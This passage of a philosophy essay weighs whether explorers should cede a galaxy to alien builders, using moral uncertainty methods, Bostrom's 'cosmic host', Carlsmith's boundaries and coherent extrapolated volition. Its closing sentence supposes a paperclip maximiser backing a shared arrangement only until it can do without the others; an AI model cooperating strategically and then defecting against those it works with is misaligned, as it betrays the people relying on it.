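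The builders' wishes could matter even if they are no guide to anything. Bostrom imagines sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who all want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open, though you are strong enough to shut it and see nothing good about the draught. (He also allows that morality might partly consist of norms that civilisations share. Their agreement would then help to make something right, and would not just be a clue that it was.)

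The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks giving other people's preferences some weight in their own right is a large part of being nice. He doesn't think only preferences matter, partly because of what that would imply about sadists and paperclip maximisers. But he is unusually open to respecting the preferences of minds that have no experiences. Aliens with their own theory of consciousness might examine our brains, find that our introspection lacks the exact mechanism they care about, and conclude that we don't count. We would think this a poor reason to ignore us, so we should hesitate to ignore other minds for a similar reason.

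The familiar prudential reasons for treating others well are fear of retaliation and of lost trade. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests a less familiar one, that a superintelligent AI might treat humans well in the hope that its own, more powerful successors will treat it the same way. Explorers who met a weaker species could reason similarly about stronger ones they had yet to meet. Van Belle is highly confident in this principle but has no empirical evidence for it. The hope is reasonable only if the stronger beings will learn how the explorers behaved and care about it, or if they reason so much like the explorers that one side's choice is evidence of the other's.

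### Whether to cede a galaxy

Suppose an explorer is 80% confident in the human-goods view, on which a galaxy is valuable if it contains things like love, joy and discovery. She is 20% confident in the wishes view, on which it matters that minds get what they want, however strange. On the human-goods view, keeping the galaxy scores 10, and ceding it to the builders scores 2 because their mirrors have some beauty. On the wishes view, keeping it scores 4 because humans want it too, but ceding it scores 10 because the builders want it much more.

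MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use the word "choiceworthiness" for how strongly a moral view favours an option. They argue that if we can compare the scores of different views, we should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. The calculation works like expected utility, with moral views in place of possible facts:

keeping: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

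ceding: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6

So she should advise keeping the galaxy, though the builders' values could still change her advice. If their opinion is good evidence for the wishes view, she should raise her 20% confidence in that view and lower her 80% confidence in the human-goods view, and she should favour ceding the galaxy if the latter falls below about 43%. The scores on the wishes view already count any importance the builders' wishes have in themselves. She should also cede the galaxy, as a matter of prudence, if keeping it would provoke retaliation that lowered the score for keeping it by more than 5.2 on both views.

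*Moral Uncertainty* uses a case like the following against the seemingly simpler rule of acting on whichever view she finds most likely. Suppose she becomes 98% sure that the builders' wishes matter but can't decide exactly how much. She gives 1% to each of 98 slightly different versions of the wishes view, all of which favour ceding the galaxy, and the remaining 2% to the human-goods view. The human-goods view is now her most likely single view, so under the rule, she would have to keep the galaxy while being 98% sure that she ought to give it up.

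Someone unsure which moral view is correct could choose the option most likely to be right, but this ignores how much is at stake. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She gives 40% probability to a view that counts only human welfare and recommends the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. She gives 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts both, and 20% to a plain ban on pork. The view she finds most likely favours the pie, but the dish most likely to be right is linguine with clams, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think that expected choiceworthiness would probably favour the lentil curry, because the views that object to the other dishes regard them as serious wrongs, and Kira would enjoy the curry only slightly less.

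Some philosophers doubt that moral uncertainty should affect what we do in the way that factual uncertainty does. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply with the case of a woman who is unsure whether chickens are persons in the sense that matters morally. She can't tell whether she is unsure what chickens experience or unsure which experiences would make them persons. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. An explorer who doubts that the builders count morally could easily be in the same position.

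### Why no rule fixes the scale

The calculation about the galaxy assumes that a score of 10 means as much on one view as on the other. If the scale of the wishes view is ten times larger, its scores become 40 and 100, and the totals become

keeping: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16

ceding: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 21.6

Now she should cede the galaxy, although she is no more confident in the wishes view than before. The answer changes once the scale is about 5.3 times larger.

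She can't work out the right scale from the wishes view's recommendations, because multiplying all its scores by ten would leave them unchanged, as with a civilisation's utility function. Some philosophers conclude that we can never compare scores across moral views. Others look for a rule that treats every view equally. Ted Lockhart proposed scoring each view's worst option 0 and its best 1, much like the rescaling that Oesterheld thought unfair to some distant civilisations. With only two options, keeping scores 1 and ceding 0 on the human-goods view, and the reverse on the wishes view. Keeping then wins by 0.8 to 0.2. Whenever two views disagree about two options, Lockhart's rule picks the option favoured by the likelier view, however much is at stake on the other.

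Applying the rule to every possible choice at once avoids this result but creates another problem. *Moral Uncertainty* compares a utilitarian view that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures and values an animal's life at half a human's. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the humans-only view and

100 + 800 × 0.5 = 500

on the wider view. If this is the best world available and an empty one is the worst, Lockhart's rule shrinks the 500 to 100. The humans, who were worth 100 on both views, are now worth only 20 on the wider one. Somebody who comes to believe that animals matter need not conclude that people matter a fifth as much as she thought.

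MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would rather match these two views where they agree, on the value of a human life. Views with nothing in common are harder to match. An explorer might know how she would weigh human goods against wishes if both turned out to matter, and she could use that weighting to compare the two views. Another explorer might think human goods and wishes couldn't be weighed against each other even if both mattered. Neither seems to be making a mistake, but only the first can do the calculation.

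Even two views that agree about every choice may differ in scale. Suppose the explorer used to think a human's welfare ten times as important as a builder's, and now thinks them equally important. She might have decided that builders matter ten times more than she thought, or that humans matter ten times less. Both conclusions would lead her to the same choices if she were certain of them, but ten times as much is at stake on the first. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that somebody in her position should divide her confidence among the different scales. If she gives 10% to the wishes view on its original scale and 10% to the version that is ten times larger, the totals are

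keeping: 8 + 0.4 + 4 = 12.4

ceding: 1.6 + 1 + 10 = 12.6

so she should just barely cede the galaxy.

Dividing her confidence in this way gives the larger scale most of the influence. Brian Hedden, another philosopher, gives an extreme example. He compares the view that total happiness matters with the view that average happiness matters, and treats a unit of each as equal. Suppose we could increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving everyone's happiness from 1 unit to 0.5. The total would rise by 6 billion units, while the average would fall by half a unit. Maximising expected choiceworthiness favours the larger population unless we are more than 99.99999999% sure that only the average matters. By the same arithmetic, a small credence in the value of a trillion builders would outweigh nearly everything else.

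MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord don't think this shows that the comparison is wrong. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, this possibility outweighed everything else, but it would have been absurd to conclude that the end of the world was less bad than people had supposed. The three philosophers accept that letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide what we do is worrying, but point out that uncertainty about facts raises the same worry. They think the problem with the scale is that we have too many ways of comparing moral views and don't yet know which is fundamental.

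### A parliament in one head

Newberry and Ord describe a method that needs no common scale. The explorer imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, so there are 80 for the human-goods view and 20 for the wishes view. They bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If nobody makes a deal, keeping the galaxy has an 80% chance and ceding it a 20% chance, so by the standards of the human-goods delegates the lottery is worth

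0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

and by those of the wishes delegates it is worth

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2

Now suppose somebody proposes that humans keep the galaxy but let the builders hang mirrors around its dimmer stars. If this scores 8.5 on the human-goods view and 9 on the wishes view, every delegate prefers it to the lottery, and all 100 will vote for it. Its expected choiceworthiness on the original scale is

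0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.6

which is less than the 8.8 for simply keeping the galaxy, so the two methods give different advice. Making the scale of the wishes view ten times larger would not affect the parliament, because its delegates would then be comparing 90 with 52 and would still take the deal.

A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that hardly anyone supported. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain as if a lottery will follow, and then choosing the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon realise that there was no lottery, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they believe in it.

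If keeping and ceding are the only options, the 20 will lose however much they care. They can do better when several decisions come up together, because they can trade their votes on matters they think trivial for votes on the galaxy. But the result then depends on how many decisions the parliament considers at a time. If it takes them one by one, it may make a series of choices that every delegate thinks worse than some other series. If it takes all the decisions of a lifetime together, nobody could work out what it would do. Its majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as those of ordinary voters can. Newberry and Ord accept these drawbacks, and admit that choosing the parliament's rules may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

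The delegates represent moral views the explorer finds plausible, not the creatures who hold them. If she is certain that prime heaps have no value, the Pebblesorters' view gets no seats, even if a trillion of them hold it. Their wishes can still influence the result, because the delegates of the wishes view will want the Pebblesorters to have their heaps.

### Latecomers among greater powers

Up to this point a human has decided how confident to be in each view. Soares thinks this is unavoidable and nothing to apologise for. He argues that concern for strange minds is a human value, because any value that can move us to act must in some sense be in us. That doesn't make the concern selfish, just as a citizen's sincere objection to putting her own nation first isn't nationalist merely because she holds it. On this view, humans should go on being fair and kind even to the ant-people.

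Soares thinks a cosmopolitan doesn't have to average everybody's preferences or be indifferent to what happens. If explorers found a region full of something that looked a little like life but plainly had no feelings, he thinks they could reasonably keep some of it in museums and clear away the rest. He also wouldn't defer to a standard that came from outside us. If a pile of sand on some planet spelled out a utility function in Morse code, we would have no reason to adopt it unless our own values gave us one.

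Bostrom thinks that humans may owe more deference than this. He uses the phrase "cosmic host" for whatever being or beings have the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. He thinks there probably is one. An infinite universe would be home to infinitely many advanced civilisations, a simulated world must have at least one simulator, and many religions hold that there is a god. The members of the host might share norms because advanced societies tend to converge, or because they have found ways to coordinate, perhaps by modelling one another's choices. Humans would then resemble a guest whose host makes odd requests, or an immigrant who obeys a law that she thinks mildly harmful. (Bostrom's practical concern is that any superintelligent AI we build should respect such norms.)

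Bostrom applies the same humility to how much say each civilisation should have. Suppose there are 10 billion humans and 990 billion builders, and humans control three-quarters of the usable energy. Humans would get half the votes under one vote per civilisation, 1% under one vote per person, and 75% under one vote per joule. Bostrom lists all these schemes as possibilities, along with extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations. He thinks it would be wrong for us to insist on the scheme that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order uses another.

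A later critic argues that this picture depends on a ladder of assumptions, each of which needs the ones below it. The other civilisations must be rational in some sense that we would recognise. They must be able to coordinate across enormous distances, and have stable preferences about what happens in places they don't control. Some of these preferences must give us moral or prudential reasons to comply, and somebody here must be able to discover what they are. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would be true about

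0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

of the time. That would still be far too high to ignore. But the critic doubts several of the assumptions. Advanced civilisations might be indifferent to the rest of the universe, hide from it, or sleep for aeons and wake up disagreeing with whatever the others had settled in the meantime. Light-speed delays would make most promises impossible to check except at the borders. And if one civilisation could impose its rules on the rest at almost no cost to itself, its rules would be a form of domination. The others might be prudent to obey, but they would have much less moral reason to.

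The last assumption in the ladder matters most to the explorers. Bostrom thinks that without any contact, our best guide to the host's moral opinions may be our own thinking about morality, helped by imagining how things look to observers with other origins. He also suggests keeping resources in reserve until we know more. Most cosmopolitans would agree with this sensible advice, but it can't settle whether the explorers should cede the galaxy.

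Soares and Bostrom would disagree more sharply if the host did make itself known and told humans not to interfere while the ant-people exterminated the Fuzzies. Soares wouldn't give up any concern for the Fuzzies to please the ant-people, and presumably wouldn't do so to please the host either. Bostrom's guest and immigrant put up with things that are odd or mildly harmful, so they are poor models for standing by during a massacre. Bostrom would need to argue that the host knew something about right and wrong that we had missed, or that disobeying it would be even worse for everyone. The first argument depends on realism or on trust in the host's reflection, as it did with the builders.

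### People who like paperclips

The explorer's scores for the galaxy don't reflect how humans came to hold it. If humans took it from the builders, handing it over would be returning it, not making a gift. Carlsmith thinks that discussions of minds with different values often neglect this side of ethics. He points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would have much the same reason as a paperclip maximiser to take living people apart, since their atoms could always produce pleasure more efficiently in some other form. Most humans would refuse to do this, and their reason would not be that it produces less of what they like.

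Carlsmith imagines a human society in which some people love paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, and they fill their garages with boxes of them. A liberal society would treat this as their own business, as it does stamp collecting or noise music. He thinks the same attitude should often apply to aliens. Someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation that was free of suffering and spent all its resources on paperclips should probably leave it mostly alone, even if she had the power to put its factories to better use. She could rightly interfere to stop the torture of children, because torture violates a boundary much more seriously than interfering does.

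Now suppose that the paperclip lovers grow rich fairly, by working harder than everyone else, and are about to acquire most of the galaxies. Everyone else will keep ample territory and be completely safe. Carlsmith still thinks that filling nearly all the galaxies with paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he says that distant galaxies aren't yet ours, whatever we hope to do with them. He compares opposing the paperclip lovers to racing another country to settle empty land, which doesn't justify the force that people may use against an invader.

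On this view, whether humans may refuse the builders' request depends on who had a claim to the galaxy before humans arrived. If nobody did, humans can keep it without wronging the builders, though sharing it might be generous. If the builders were already using its light for their mirrors, humans may have no right to it, even if happy people are worth far more than mirrors. Carlsmith admits that it is often hard to say when something comes to belong to somebody. He also doesn't claim that most minds would accept this kind of ethics, and he warns that a future could respect every boundary and still contain no love or joy. For love and joy to survive, somebody who cares about them must have enough power to preserve them.

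Boundaries are awkward to include in a calculation of expected choiceworthiness. The explorer could add a view that absolutely forbids taking what belongs to others, but she would need a score for breaking that prohibition. Any finite score looks arbitrary, and with an infinitely bad one the prohibition would override every other consideration, even if she had only the slightest confidence in it.

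### Whose wishes to extrapolate

The same disputes affect coherent extrapolated volition, because somebody has to tell the AI whose wishes to start from.

Starting from one person's values assumes that her reflection would take proper account of everyone else. Others might lose little if she came to care about them all, but nothing in the process would correct her if she didn't. Yudkowsky thought even a team of programmers who could put their own wishes in charge should include all of humanity's. He appealed to fairness, not being a jerk, and acting as you would want others to act in your place.

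Carlsmith asks why these reasons should stop at humans. He imagines a world that humans already share with AIs whose interests matter morally and whose values are very different from ours. He argues that excluding these AIs because they aren't human would be mere prejudice. If we excluded them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, the same reason would apply to many humans, and eventually to everyone except the programmers. His argument seems to apply equally well to aliens who live among us.

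A defender of starting from human values can reply that if humans would care about the builders after reflection, the builders' wishes will count because we care about them. That may be true, but then whether their wishes count depends on our goodwill. Humans probably wouldn't accept the same arrangement if the builders were running the process and promised to consider us.

Starting from all sentient beings avoids this, but it assumes that sentience is the right place to draw the line. A species of unfeeling crystals would get no say, even if we could have fascinating conversations with it. This approach also assumes that we can extrapolate the values of minds that have never reflected. A mouse that understood economics and had thought about its values for a century would have very little in common with the original mouse. Somebody would also have to decide how to count the beings included.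 If every individual counted equally, a species that could copy itself easily could gain as much influence as it liked. The humility Bostrom recommends would widen the group further, to include powers that nobody on Earth has met.

Widening the group also leaves the AI less to do, because under Yudkowsky's proposal it acts only where the members' wishes converge. One person's wishes might settle what to do with every star. Humans and builders might agree only on preventing collisions and putting out fires. A paperclip maximiser in the group might support firefighting only until it had enough steel to manage without the others.
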